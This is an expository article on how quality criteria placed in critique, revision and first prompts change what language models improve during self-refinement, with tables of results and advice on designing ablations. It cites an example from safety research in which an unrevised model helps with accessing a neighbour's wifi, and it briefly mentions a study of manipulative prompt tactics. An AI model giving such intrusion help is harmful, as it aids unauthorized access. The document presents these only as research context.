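# Criteria in Refinement Prompts: How Stated Quality Standards Change What a Language Model Improves

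## How a model revises its own output, and where criteria enter

People often ask a language model to revise an answer it has given them. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that about one in ten of 159,134 queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, asked for a revision of some kind. The user may write only "make this better", or may name a quality the new version should have, for example that every claim comes from the attached document. A quality standard stated in words like this is a criterion.

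Developers also automate the exchange with a program that sends the request, and the model writes both an assessment of its first answer and a new answer. This is called self-refinement when the model gets no outside feedback about what is wrong. It is inexpensive and needs no further training, so the wording of the request is most of what a developer can change.

### From a constitution to a loop

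An early version came out of safety training. In *Constitutional AI*, from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels marking which answers were harmful. They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out bad behavior, such as a request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. The model recommended an app. The researchers then appended a critique request, which asked the model to identify ways its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. After the critique, they appended a revision request, which asked the model to rewrite the answer without any such content. The rewritten answer advised against accessing the neighbor's wifi.

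Each pair of requests expressed one of 16 written principles, which together form the "constitution" of the title. The answer to each prompt went through four rounds of revision, and the program drew a principle at random for each round. The revised answers then became training data for another model.

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for the revision directly, without a critique. Small models did worse this way, but large models did about as well. Many of the largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated when the researchers read them, although the revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals. A plausible explanation is that the revision request, which named the same harms, was already producing most of the improvement.

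Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, dropped the training stage and turned critique and revision into a general procedure for any task. It uses one model $M$ and three prompts. With $x$ for the user's input and $\|$ for joining pieces of text, it runs as follows:

1. **Draft.** The model answers the input: $y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \| x)$.
2. **Critique.** The model receives the input and its latest answer and writes feedback: $fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \| x \| y_t)$.
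3. **Stopping rule.** The program checks a condition, $\text{stop}(fb_t, t)$. If it holds, the program returns $y_t$.
4. **Revision.** Otherwise the model writes a new answer with the whole history in view, $y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \| x \| y_0 \| fb_0 \| \dots \| y_t \| fb_t)$, and the program goes back to step 2.

Between rounds, the text in the prompt changes but the model's weights don't, so a critique can help only by adding something useful to the prompt. Madaan and colleagues therefore used worked examples to steer the model toward critiques that address a particular phrase and propose a particular change, and these did better in their tests than generic ones. The models they used (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4) are long out of date, but later studies still use much the same loop.

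The stopping rule determines which answer the experiment scores. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds and let some tasks end earlier if the critique contained a stop signal. Lee and colleagues let the model decide when to stop, up to a limit of five turns, and most models stopped around the third or fourth turn with most of their answers still failing. Returning the last version is also risky when quality goes up and down. In one acronym-writing example from *Self-Refine*, the model's own scores over four rounds were 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, so for that task the program kept the best-scored version. For dialogue, it also kept the best-scored version but excluded the first draft, however good it was.

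### One question through the loop

Suppose a museum's notice reads, "Open Tuesday to Sunday, 10 to 5. Late opening until 9 on the first Friday of each month." A visitor gives a model the notice and asks whether the museum is open on Friday evenings. The model drafts the answer, "Yes, the museum stays open late on Fridays, and evenings are usually quieter."

The program now asks the model to improve this answer. A typical critique might be that it is correct but brief and could be more welcoming. The model then writes: "Yes! The museum stays open until 9 on Fridays, and a quiet evening is a lovely time to see the collection. Check the website before you travel." This version is warmer and longer but still wrong about three Fridays out of four. It also expands the remark about quiet evenings, which has no basis in the notice.

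Suppose the critique request includes the criterion that the notice must support every statement in the answer. To apply it, the model has to compare the answer's statements with the notice, and two of them fail. Late opening applies only to the first Friday, and the notice doesn't mention crowds. The model then revises the answer to "Only on the first Friday of the month, when it stays open until 9. On other Fridays it closes at 5."

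The example is invented, and real runs are less clear-cut. A capable model may well catch the Friday error when asked only to improve the answer, and a weaker one may label every statement as supported and change nothing. The criterion changes the comparison the model is asked to make. "Improve this" doesn't specify what counts as better, so a model can easily settle for making the answer friendlier or longer.

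### Four places for a criterion

In the museum example, the criterion appeared in the critique request. It could also have appeared in three other places, with a different effect in each.

In the first prompt, a criterion shapes the draft, and if it works there is less left to repair. In the critique prompt it directs the search for faults. In the revision prompt it sets the aim of the rewrite, whatever the critique happened to find. The judge's instructions are the odd case. A criterion there changes no output at all, but it determines which changes count as improvements. (A judge is whoever scores the outputs, a person or another model.)

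Published procedures differ greatly in what they put in these places. For example, *GIER* (Dewri, 2025) gave models short descriptions of possible faults and, in each of five rounds, had them score their own answers against each fault from 0 to 10, explain the scores and revise.

| Procedure | First prompt | Critique | Revision | Judge or measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, revision stage | none | one principle about harm | the same principle | harmlessness, scored by a model trained on human preferences |
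| Madaan and colleagues, dialogue | ten qualities | the same ten, each scored | the same ten, with the scores | the same ten |
| Madaan and colleagues, code readability | none (the code already exists) | "readability" | "fix the code" | share of meaningful variable names, comments per line, number of functions |
| Dewri, scientific claims | five faults | the same five | the same five | correct verdict, key evidence quoted, overlap with the source |
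| Lee and colleagues, self-refinement | none | no separate step | none | a checklist for each question |

The readability row shows how much the criteria can differ from one place to another. The model was given one word, and the researchers counted three things that the word might mean. The dialogue task is meant to use the same ten qualities (relevant, informative, safe, fluent and so on) everywhere, so that a higher score after revision cannot come simply from the model learning late what the judge would look for. That design is fairer on paper, but the first prompt as printed omits "safe" and explains the desired trait "interesting" as "The response is not interesting". The model may therefore have written its first draft from a worse statement of the criteria than it had for the revision.

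Bai and colleagues also used principles to judge answers in the next stage of training. They gave a model two answers to the same prompt, along with a principle for choosing the less harmful one, and used its choices as the signal for further training. The same kind of principle can therefore serve as an instruction for writing an answer or as a standard for judging one.

### Describing a fault or prescribing a repair

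Wording matters as well as position. Dewri contrasts two ways of asking for more readable text. One is to prescribe the repair by telling the model to break up long sentences, put the ideas in a logical order, and add transition phrases. The other is to describe the fault by telling it that the response lacks clear and coherent flow and that readers struggle to follow it.

A model can follow a prescribed repair, such as shortening sentences, without diagnosing anything. If the sentences were already short and the real problem was a missing step in the argument, the model may shorten them further and still omit the step. A prompt that describes the fault leaves the remedy open, so the model could supply the missing step, but it first has to notice that the step is missing. Success with a prescribed repair is therefore evidence of instruction-following, while success with a described fault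 is some evidence that the model can find the problem.

Dewri's own prompts blur this distinction. One fault listed for the scientific-claims task is that a rationale does not tie its reasoning to specific quotes from the source. This comes close to telling the model to quote, and the prompt also includes formatting rules for quotations. Dewri seems to have moved in this direction during the pilot work, which began with eight carefully separated faults for that task and ended with five because the original set did not reliably produce the intended changes. Dewri concluded that models act more dependably on faults tied to easily observable behavior, and that long or overlapping definitions hinder them. These are a practitioner's impressions from small trials, but they suggest that a criterion works best when it makes the repair nearly obvious.

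### What the model learns about its errors

Bai and colleagues wrote principles that applied to any harmful request, but criteria have since become narrower. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces a move from single overall judgments toward rubrics, a term borrowed from education for explicit, structured sets of criteria. Some rubrics score several dimensions of quality separately. The most detailed consist of yes-or-no items, and researchers now often write a new list for each task or question.

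Checklists let researchers control how much a model is told about its own failures. *RefineBench* consists of 1,000 problems, ranging from mathematics to California bar exam essay questions, with about ten checklist items each. An answer passes only if the judge, GPT-4.1, marks every item as met. In self-refinement, the model sees neither the checklist nor the judge's marks. In guided refinement, it receives a list after each turn of the items its answer failed.

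Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, passed 29.5% of the problems with its first answers. After five turns, it passed 31.3% with self-refinement and 94.7% with guided refinement. The model, the problems and the judge were the same, so the difference comes from the information supplied. The guided figure measures how well a model carries out corrections taken from the marking scheme, without having to find the faults itself. When the researchers revealed only half of the checklist items, models handled those well but still struggled with the rest.

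A model may therefore be able to revise with guidance even if it cannot criticize its own work well enough to self-refine. Madaan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they examined their loop's failures on code and mathematics. Only 6% of the failures came from applying good feedback incorrectly. In the others, the feedback had put the error in the wrong place or proposed an unsuitable fix.

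Even a little outside information can change the result of revision. On grade-school math problems, GPT-3.5 scored 64.1% both before and after the ordinary refinement loop. It scored 68.9% with an oracle, a signal from the answer key that limited revision to wrong answers. The oracle gave no hint about what the mistake was, but it kept the model from revising answers that were already right.

Revision with tools or retrieval gives the model a different kind of evidence, such as a compiler's error message, the result of running the code, or a page from a search engine. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that the models of its day could not improve their reasoning unaided, and treated correction with code execution, search engines or calculators as a separate and more promising case. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024),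 made the same distinction. It found that self-correction worked where reliable external feedback was available, but found no earlier study showing that it worked in general tasks with feedback from a prompted model alone. Whether or not this is still true, a failed test can reveal an error that the model might never have found by rereading its own code. But a test only checks what it covers, so success at repairing code this way is no evidence that a model can make an essay more relevant.

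Naming a criterion falls between these arrangements because it gives the model a standard without saying whether the output meets it. Lee and colleagues also tested this by showing models the complete checklist without marking which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then passed 75.8% of the problems by the fifth turn, and Llama 3.1 70B, a much weaker model, went from 4.7% to 48.2%. The models achieved most of the gain from guidance without anyone pointing out their errors. But these criteria were unusually informative, and one such as "be well grounded" offers far less help. For most problems, the researchers had language models draft the checklist from a reference answer and then corrected it by hand, so an item could give away part of the solution. The judge also marked the answers against the same checklist.

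## Stating criteria before the first draft and stating them at revision

Lee and colleagues showed their models the checklist only after the first answer. The checklist added 44.5 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's final score, but that gain may not have required revision. Someone who has a checklist can put it in the first prompt, and the model might then write the better answer in one call instead of several.

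### A requirement that the first prompt left out

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* raises this objection to earlier claims for self-refinement. Suppose the critique prompt states an easily stated requirement that the first prompt omits, such as that a text must contain certain words or that code must run fast. The revised answer then benefits from both a second attempt and a fuller instruction, and a higher score could come from either.

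The test case was a task introduced by Madaan and colleagues, often called CommonGen-Hard. The model has to write a text using every word in a list of 20 to 30, and its score is the percentage of words it includes. Self-refinement raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0 to 67.0, one of the largest gains in their study. They thought this was because of the length of the list, since a first draft will probably miss some words and revision gives the model more chances to fit them in.

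However, their first prompt did not include an instruction to use every word. It contained ten examples, each a list of words followed by a sentence, and then the long list. The requirement first appeared in the critique prompt, as a question about which concepts were missing. The critics reran the experiment on a later version of ChatGPT and also tried a new first prompt, which asked for "a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts".

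| First prompt | First draft (1 call) | After self-refinement (7 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues reported it | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| New, with the requirement stated | 81.8 | 75.1 |

The new prompt did better in one call than the original did in seven, and self-refinement then made the result worse. This task should have suited revision unusually well because, as *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* points out, checking whether a word is present is easy.

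The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the criterion, though. The new prompt asks for a paragraph, while the original examples showed single sentences, and a paragraph has more room for 30 words. As printed, the new prompt also has no examples. Some of the jump from 53.0 to 81.8 may therefore come from length. The later drop may also be partly due to the critique prompt, which still asked what was missing from "the sentence" and may have pushed the model back toward shorter text, but this wasn't tested. The original claim still fails, because the better first prompt beat self-refinement regardless of why it was better.

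The survey turns the objection into a general standard. An experiment on whether models can correct themselves should start from the "best-possible initial responses", meaning drafts written with all the information that the revision step will have. Neither founding study meets this standard. In Constitutional AI, the first prompt deliberately didn't ask for harmless answers. In some of the tasks that Madaan and colleagues used, the instructions or examples for the first draft didn't match the task properly. The survey treats comparing the final output with other methods as a separate question. A weak first draft is acceptable in that comparison, but the other methods must get a similar amount of computation.

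### The GIER experiment

Dewri's GIER study comes closer to a fair test because it uses the same criteria in the first prompt and at revision. GPT-4.1 first did each task with no criteria, then did it again with the criteria in the first prompt, and then revised that second answer for five rounds. The first prompt simply lists the criteria as faults and tells the model to avoid them carefully. In one task, for example, the "coverage" fault is that the rationale leaves out some of the independent lines of reasoning that could settle the question.

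The revision prompt asks for much more. It contains the task, the latest answer, the same list of faults and a record of all the earlier assessments, and the model has to do four things:

1. Score the latest answer on each fault from 0 to 10 and explain the score, where 10 means "absolutely no room for improvement".
2. Compare this assessment with the earlier ones, and bring back anything that an earlier version did better.
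3. Write one consolidated plan for the revision.
4. Revise the answer, if necessary.

Dewri tested this on 100 items from each of three datasets. In SciFact, the model reads the abstract of a scientific paper, decides whether it supports or refutes a claim, and justifies the decision. The dataset marks sets of sentences in the abstract, and each set counts as evidence on its own. Of the 100 items, 75 had at least two sets. Recall is the share of these sets that the justification quotes, and a set counts as quoted if the justification quotes at least part of every sentence in it.

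In PrivacyQA, the model decides whether a privacy policy answers a user's question and, if it does, selects the sentences that answer it. The only two criteria are whether the model leaves out relevant information and whether it strays into other privacy topics. Recall is the share of the correct sentences that the model selects.

In the third dataset, e-SNLI, the model reads two short statements, decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and gives a reason. The five criteria cover mistakes with numbers, references, logic, word meanings and common sense. GPT-4.1 splits the human explanation and the model's text into single steps, and a smaller language model checks whether the model's steps entail or contradict each human step. A contradiction counts as a match because the measure is whether the model raised the same point as the human, even if only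 to disagree.

These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Measure | No criteria | Criteria in first prompt | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, recall of evidence | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| PrivacyQA, recall of sentences | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| e-SNLI, match with human reasoning | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

### Where the gain arose

Dewri's headline figures compare the first column with the last: 63% to 85%, 44% to 66% and 62% to 71%. The first prompt and revision contributed differently to each gain. In SciFact, each added 11 points. In PrivacyQA, the first prompt added one point and revision added 21. In e-SNLI, the first prompt added 13 points and revision lowered the score by four, so the full procedure did slightly worse than a single call with the criteria in it.

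One SciFact example shows how revision can help even when the model already has the criterion. The claim was that calcium cycling produces heat in fat cells only with the help of the protein UCP1, and the abstract refutes it with two pieces of evidence. Without criteria, GPT-4.1 quoted only one of them. When it assessed coverage in the first revision round, it noted that the rationale didn't mention how certain receptors activate the process, and the final version quoted that passage too. An omission is probably easier to find once there is a draft to compare with the source.

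The same explanation would fit PrivacyQA, where the model could reread the policy with its own selection in view. But the model also selected more wrong sentences as it went on, so part of the higher recall may come from selecting sentences less strictly.

There was less for revision to improve in the e-SNLI task. In the first round, GPT-4.1 suggested improvements to all 100 of its SciFact answers but found nothing to improve in 27 of its e-SNLI answers. The measure also favored revision, because it counted steps in the critiques as well as those in the answer. For 34.5% of the human steps, the best match was in a critique. The first draft still scored higher, even though it had no critique to draw on.

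Dewri tested significance only for the change from the first draft with criteria to the revised versions. The recall gains from revision are clearly distinguishable from chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 7 to 16 points in SciFact and 13 to 28 in PrivacyQA, but the drop in e-SNLI is not. Dewri did not test the gains from the first prompt, and with only 100 items per task, they could be due to chance.

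Most of the improvement came by the third round. SciFact recall had peaked by then, and PrivacyQA had gained 18 of its 21 points. Stopping there would also save money, because the prompt includes the whole history and reached 20,296 tokens for one PrivacyQA item in round five.

Label accuracy, the share of items the model decided correctly, didn't change significantly in any task. It stayed at 0.92 in SciFact and went from 0.57 to 0.55 in e-SNLI. In PrivacyQA it fell from 0.70 to 0.63, and the confidence interval runs from a loss of 16 points to a gain of one, so a real decline is quite possible. GPT-4.1 did revise some labels, but it got most of them wrong (13 of 19 in PrivacyQA and 12 of 19 in e-SNLI). The improvement appeared in the quality of the justification or selection, which the criteria addressed.

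For the other three models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, Dewri reports only the draft with criteria and the final version, which doesn't show how much the criteria in the first prompt helped. Revision raised recall by five to seven points in SciFact and three to eight in PrivacyQA. In e-SNLI all three gained from revision, unlike GPT-4.1, and Llama rose from 0.50 to 0.75. GPT-4.1 had already reached 0.75 with the criteria in its first prompt, so perhaps a stronger model applies some criteria in one pass while a weaker one needs several. The generous measure could also explain part of these gains. All four models are now old, and newer ones may apply more of the criteria in the first draft.

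### What the design leaves open

GIER reports that revision added 11 points on SciFact and 21 on PrivacyQA even though the first prompt already contained the criteria. This answers one part of the objection, because it suggests that supplying a missing requirement is not the only benefit of revision.

It doesn't follow that the criteria in the revision prompt caused those gains, because no arm of the experiment revised repeatedly without criteria. Let $S(a, b)$ be the score, where $a$ is 1 if the first prompt states the criteria and 0 if it doesn't. Let $b$ be 1 for revision with criteria, 0 for revision without them, and a dash for no revision. The experiment measured $S(0,-)$, $S(1,-)$ and $S(1,1)$. The gain from revision is then a sum of two effects:

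$$S(1,1) - S(1,-) = \big[S(1,1) - S(1,0)\big] + \big[S(1,0) - S(1,-)\big]$$

The difference $S(1,1) - S(1,0)$ is what the criteria add to the revision, and $S(1,0) - S(1,-)$ is what the model would gain from simply trying again. Without $S(1,0)$, the 11 points in SciFact could come entirely from the criteria or entirely from trying again. Scoring and explaining are a further factor. When Dewri removed them but kept the criteria, final recall fell in both SciFact and PrivacyQA.

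An experimental condition without criteria is easy to set up. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) describes an experiment that compares vague prompts, which only ask for something better, with prompts that give specific guidance. The vague prompts come in three wordings, to check that the results don't depend on the verb "improve".

Madaan and colleagues also ran a comparison close to the missing one. On code optimization, where the whole task is to make a program faster, ChatGPT optimized 23.9% of programs in its first drafts. It reached 24.8% when it revised with no critique, 26.0% with generic critiques such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and 27.5% with specific ones. A generic critique does little more than name the criterion, so on this task revising, naming the criterion and diagnosing the fault each seem to have added about a percentage point. Chance could account for some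 of these small differences.

Lee and colleagues measured the difference $S(0,1) - S(0,0)$ at 44.5 points. Their two revision prompts were almost the same apart from the checklist. GIER's fault descriptions are much more general than those checklists, so the result doesn't establish what the descriptions added.

GIER's first prompt may also be weaker than it could be. It lists the faults but doesn't tell the model to use them, whereas the revision prompt requires an assessment and a plan. A first prompt that told the model to list every line of evidence before writing might have narrowed the gap. GIER also doesn't include a comparison at equal compute, such as pooling the evidence from six independent drafts.

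### Criteria that arrive after the draft

Dewri also did not test stating the criteria only at revision, as happens when a user realizes what is wrong with an answer after reading it. Two larger studies compared early and late requirements directly, and their results appear to conflict.

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on programming problems with five extra requirements each, such as a maximum line length or a limit on the branches in a function. The models either received all five requirements in the first prompt or wrote a solution first and then received the requirements one at a time. Programs checked whether the code met the requirements and still worked.

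Models met all the requirements more often when they were given them after the first draft rather than before it, by 3 to 4.5 percentage points on everyday programming problems and about 8 points on contest problems. But on the everyday problems, the share of working solutions fell by 9.3% of its original value when the requirements came after the draft, compared with 5.8% when they came before it.

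These are averages, and some strong models showed the opposite pattern. On everyday problems, Claude 4 Opus met all five requirements 46.8% of the time when given them at the start and 42.1% when given them later. On contest problems, Claude 4 Sonnet lost 9.0% of its working solutions with early requirements and only 2.1% with late ones. The late requirements also came one per turn, so timing wasn't the only difference. Zhong and colleagues found that models followed the first item best when they got everything at once, and the latest item best when they got one at a time. Models may therefore follow a criterion in a revision prompt better partly because it is recent.

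Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found late information far more damaging. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how fast Jay makes snowballs, how many Jay wants and how quickly they melt. Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the full instruction at the start.

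Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the lost performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction, 59.1 when the instruction arrived in pieces, and 76.6 when a last turn repeated all the pieces together. In that last turn, the model had the same information as in the full instruction, along with its own earlier attempts. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on those answers.

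The two results are consistent if the effect of delaying a requirement depends on how much of the answer it changes. A limit on line length leaves the solution intact, so the model can write working code first and reformat it later. The rate at which snowballs melt affects the answer itself, so a draft written without it gives the model something wrong to build on. On this reading, criteria about format or missing quotations can wait until revision with little harm, but criteria that determine the answer's content, such as the intended reader or the permitted sources, belong in the first prompt, even if the revision prompt repeats them.

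## How to isolate the effect of one criterion

Dewri's SciFact prompt contained five criteria, and recall of the evidence rose by 11 points over five rounds of revision. Any one of the criteria could have produced that gain, and another could have reduced it. To measure each criterion's effect, a researcher has to change the list of criteria and keep everything else the same. Removing one component and measuring the difference is called an ablation.

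### The table an ablation should fill

Naming a criterion can change more than the property it names. A model that has to quote its source may write a longer answer, and a model that has to be brief may leave out a condition that matters. The result of an ablation is therefore a table, with a row for each criterion in the prompt and a column for each property of the output:

| Criterion in the prompt | Groundedness | Coverage | Concision |
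|---|---|---|---|
| "Support every statement from the source" | target effect | side effect | side effect |
| "Answer every part of the question" | side effect | target effect | side effect |
| "Be brief" | side effect | side effect | target effect |

The table can include columns for properties that no criterion mentions. A column for correctness is often worth adding, because side effects on unmeasured properties go unnoticed.

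*Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a completed table of this kind, though its rows are prompt sentences rather than quality criteria. The task was to detect gratitude in social media posts. The columns give each sentence's effect on recall, precision and F1, a score that combines the two. For example, telling the model that the text came from a social media post lowered recall by 0.01 and didn't change precision or F1. Seven ways of introducing the text or wording the task changed no score by more than 0.01. Many rows in such a table may show almost no effect.

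### Removing, adding and testing every combination

Let $S_j(C)$ be the average score on property $j$ when the revision prompt contains the set of criteria $C$, and let $F$ be the full set. There are two inexpensive ways to fill the cell for criterion $i$:

$$\text{removal}_{ij} = S_j(F) - S_j(F \setminus \{i\}) \qquad\qquad \text{addition}_{ij} = S_j(\{i\}) - S_j(\varnothing)$$

With $k$ criteria, either design takes $k+1$ arms, or versions of the prompt to test. Removal measures what a criterion contributes alongside the others in an existing prompt. This can differ considerably from the criterion's effect alone, which addition measures.

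Here is an invented example. A model revises its answers, and their grounding scores out of 100 are:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 50 | 56 |
| **With A** | 60 | 61 |

Adding criterion A to a prompt with neither criterion raises the score by 10 points (from 50 to 60), but removing it from a prompt with both lowers the score by only 5 (from 61 to 56). Adding B raises the score by 6, and removing it lowers the score by 1. The figures differ because A and B overlap. If A is "support every statement from the source" and B is "quote the source", a model that follows one has already done much of what the other requires.

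A researcher who ran only the removals might cut B as useless, and would credit the two criteria with a total of 6 points when together they gained 11. One who ran only the additions would credit them with 16. In the extreme case, if two criteria are paraphrases of each other, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both loses the whole gain. Adding criteria one at a time, however, misses those that help only in combination.

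Testing all the combinations avoids this. The four scores in the example fit the equation

$$S = 50 + 10A + 6B - 5AB$$

where $A$ and $B$ are 1 when the prompt includes the criterion and 0 when it doesn't. The last term, −5, is the interaction, which here measures the overlap. A's average effect, with and without B present, is 7.5 points and B's is 3.5, and these do add up to 11.

A full factorial design needs $2^k$ arms for $k$ criteria. For GIER's five SciFact criteria, that means 32 arms, or 16,000 revisions at 100 items and five rounds each. The removal design has six arms and needs 3,000 revisions. The extra revisions make the estimates somewhat more precise, since each criterion's average effect compares 16 arms with the other 16.

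Researchers have run full designs of this size on other parts of prompts. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) switched one feature of the system prompt and four manipulative tactics in the user's message on and off in every combination, giving 32 prompts for the same set of tasks. It estimated the average effect of each on several outcomes, including deference, verbosity and factuality. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) extends this approach to prompts with several possible texts in each position. It runs every combination and uses regression to separate the effects.

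Testing every combination becomes impractical when there are many components. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 prompt components, including role descriptions, worked examples and self-checks, and a full test would have needed 32,768 arms. It instead allowed exactly three components per prompt, which left 455 possible prompts, and tested 21 of them on the same 200 math problems. This is a reasonable way to find promising components, but it can't estimate the overlaps between the 105 pairs of components. Since every prompt has three components, adding one always means dropping another, so the design can rank components against each other but can't measure what one adds to an empty prompt.

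For five or six criteria, a sensible compromise is to run all the additions and all the removals, which takes 12 arms for five criteria. If the effect estimates from adding and removing a criterion roughly agree, overlap with other criteria is probably not distorting them much. If they disagree, the researcher can test the pairs of criteria suspected of overlapping.

### Controls

Two arms may produce different results for reasons other than the meaning of the criterion. The most obvious reason is that one arm had an extra attempt, so in an addition experiment the arm with no criteria has to revise as many times as the others. GIER had no such arm. All the arms should also start from the same drafts, so that none has better drafts by chance.

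In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) isolated one step of another procedure by keeping its starting material the same. A model wrote eight solutions to each math problem, and Mirzaei compared two ways of choosing the final answer. Either the model picked the best solution, or a program counted which answer came up most often. On competition problems, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 46.7% when it picked and 58.0% when the program counted. Both methods used the same eight solutions, so only the way of choosing between them could explain the gap.

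#### Prompt length and wording

Adding a criterion also makes the prompt longer, and any extra instruction may make a model more careful. An irrelevant criterion of about the same length can test this. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used this kind of control to test a reminder meant to stop models from seeing correlations that aren't there. The control reminder only told the model to consider both groups and format its choice clearly. Both reminders changed the model's internal features for structure and instructions, but only the reminder about correlations substantially increased the features for analytical and causal reasoning.

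Irrelevant text isn't always harmless, however. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), models that read several candidate solutions to a problem did worse than models that solved it afresh. Much of the loss remained when the researchers replaced the candidates with similarly long solutions to unrelated problems. In that arm, 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. An irrelevant criterion could similarly distract a model and make the real one look good by comparison, so an experiment also needs the arm with no criterion.

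Rewording a criterion tests whether its effect depends on its meaning or on a particular phrase. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), a study of how repetition affects models' responses, tried three wordings of the same classification task. In an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, the effect stayed between −0.32 and −0.27 across all three.

The order of the criteria also affects the result. Zhong and colleagues found that models given several requirements at once follow the first one best, so removing the first criterion moves the second into its position. Shuffling the order for each item would average out this effect.

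When a researcher changes the wording and structure of a list of criteria together, it is hard to tell which change caused the effect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which trained models against different kinds of rubric, addressed this by adding an arm that restated each old criterion in the style of the new rubric. The number of criteria, their weights and the way their scores combined stayed the same, so this arm differed from the old rubric only in style.

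#### Computation and length of output

A model that has to score and explain five criteria writes far more text than one that only revises. Mirzaei controls for this by counting every token a method generates, including its critiques, and comparing the method with a simple alternative that uses the same number of tokens, which is to solve the problem repeatedly and take the most common answer. On competition problems, three rounds of Self-Refine on a 7-billion-parameter model used 2,627 tokens per question and a single solution used 543, but both scored 66.7%. Repeated solving with as many tokens as Self-Refine scored 73.0%.

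That alternative needs short answers that a program can match, so it won't work for essays. A researcher testing criteria for essays could instead give the arm without criteria extra rounds until the token counts are similar. The researcher also needs to check the length of the final output, because a longer answer has more chances to include the right evidence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested for this by cutting the maximum response length for one of its training methods from 8,192 tokens to 4,096.

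It also helps to check that the model did what each arm was meant to make it do. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which a model tries again if it marks its own answer wrong. The smallest model marked all its answers correct and never tried again, so its Reflexion score was the score of a single attempt. In an experiment on criteria, the equivalent check is to count how many outputs each arm changed.

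#### Paired comparisons

Every arm of the experiment should use the same items. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) first compared questions with and without detailed marking criteria, but the two groups also differed in other ways. It therefore took the 12 questions with the most detailed rubrics, removed the criteria, and had the same six judges grade the same answer sheets again.

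If both arms use the same items, the researcher can calculate a difference $d_i$ for each item and test the average, $\bar d$. The standard error of this average is $s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of items. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some items being harder than others. In Mirzaei's study, which used 150 questions per benchmark, the standard error was usually between 1.3 and 3.2 points, so the study could detect differences of about five or six points. Unpaired comparisons would have had standard errors about 1.4 times as large.

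Small experiments can miss large effects. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared an instruction to answer very briefly with a filler-text control, using 38 items for Llama 3.1 8B. The two arms differed by 10.1 points, but the p-value was 0.075, so the gap could be due to chance.

A full table also makes false positives likely. Five criteria and five properties give 25 cells, and at the usual 5% threshold about one will look significant even if no criterion has an effect. Mirzaei used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Applying the correction separately to each model and benchmark left ten of the 36 comparisons significant, while applying it to all 36 together left only two.

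### What happened when GIER lost a criterion

In tests on GPT-4.1, Dewri removed criteria from the revision step. Another test kept all the criteria but left out the scoring and explanation. The tables below give the relative change in each final score, so −10% on a score of 0.50 means a drop to 0.45. A negative change means the removed part had been raising the score.

In SciFact, grounding is the share of the justification's tokens that match text in the abstract:

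| SciFact: what was removed | Label accuracy | Recall of evidence | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (actual score) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Coverage | −1.0% | −23.5% | +9.5% |
| Conciseness | −2.1% | +4.7% | −11.1% |
| Scoring and explanation | no change | −8.2% | −19.0% |

Removing the coverage criterion lowered recall from 0.85 to about 0.65, a large target effect. It also raised grounding, which was a side effect.

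The grounding column is harder to interpret. A justification with 60 quoted words out of 100 scores 0.60. If the model adds 20 words of accurate explanation, the score falls to 0.50, although the source supports the answer equally well. The measure therefore favors shorter justifications, and Dewri uses it for both grounding and conciseness. When grounding fell by 11.1% without the conciseness criterion, the model may just have been writing more around the same quotations. Coverage's side effect could have the same cause, since a justification that combines several pieces of evidence needs more linking text.

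Dewri never removed the criteria on grounding, outside knowledge or unsupported emphasis, so three of the five rows are missing. The grounding row would show whether asking for grounding increased it. Even that result would have been hard to interpret, because the prompt's separate rules for quotations would have remained.

In PrivacyQA, "thematic overreach" is the criterion against straying into other privacy topics. Drift is how far the wrongly selected sentences are, on average, from the question's topic, where 0 means the same topic and 1 means a neighboring one.

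| PrivacyQA: what was removed | Decision accuracy | Precision | Recall | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (actual score) | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.36 |
| Coverage | +14.3% | +35.8% | −48.5% | −63.2% |
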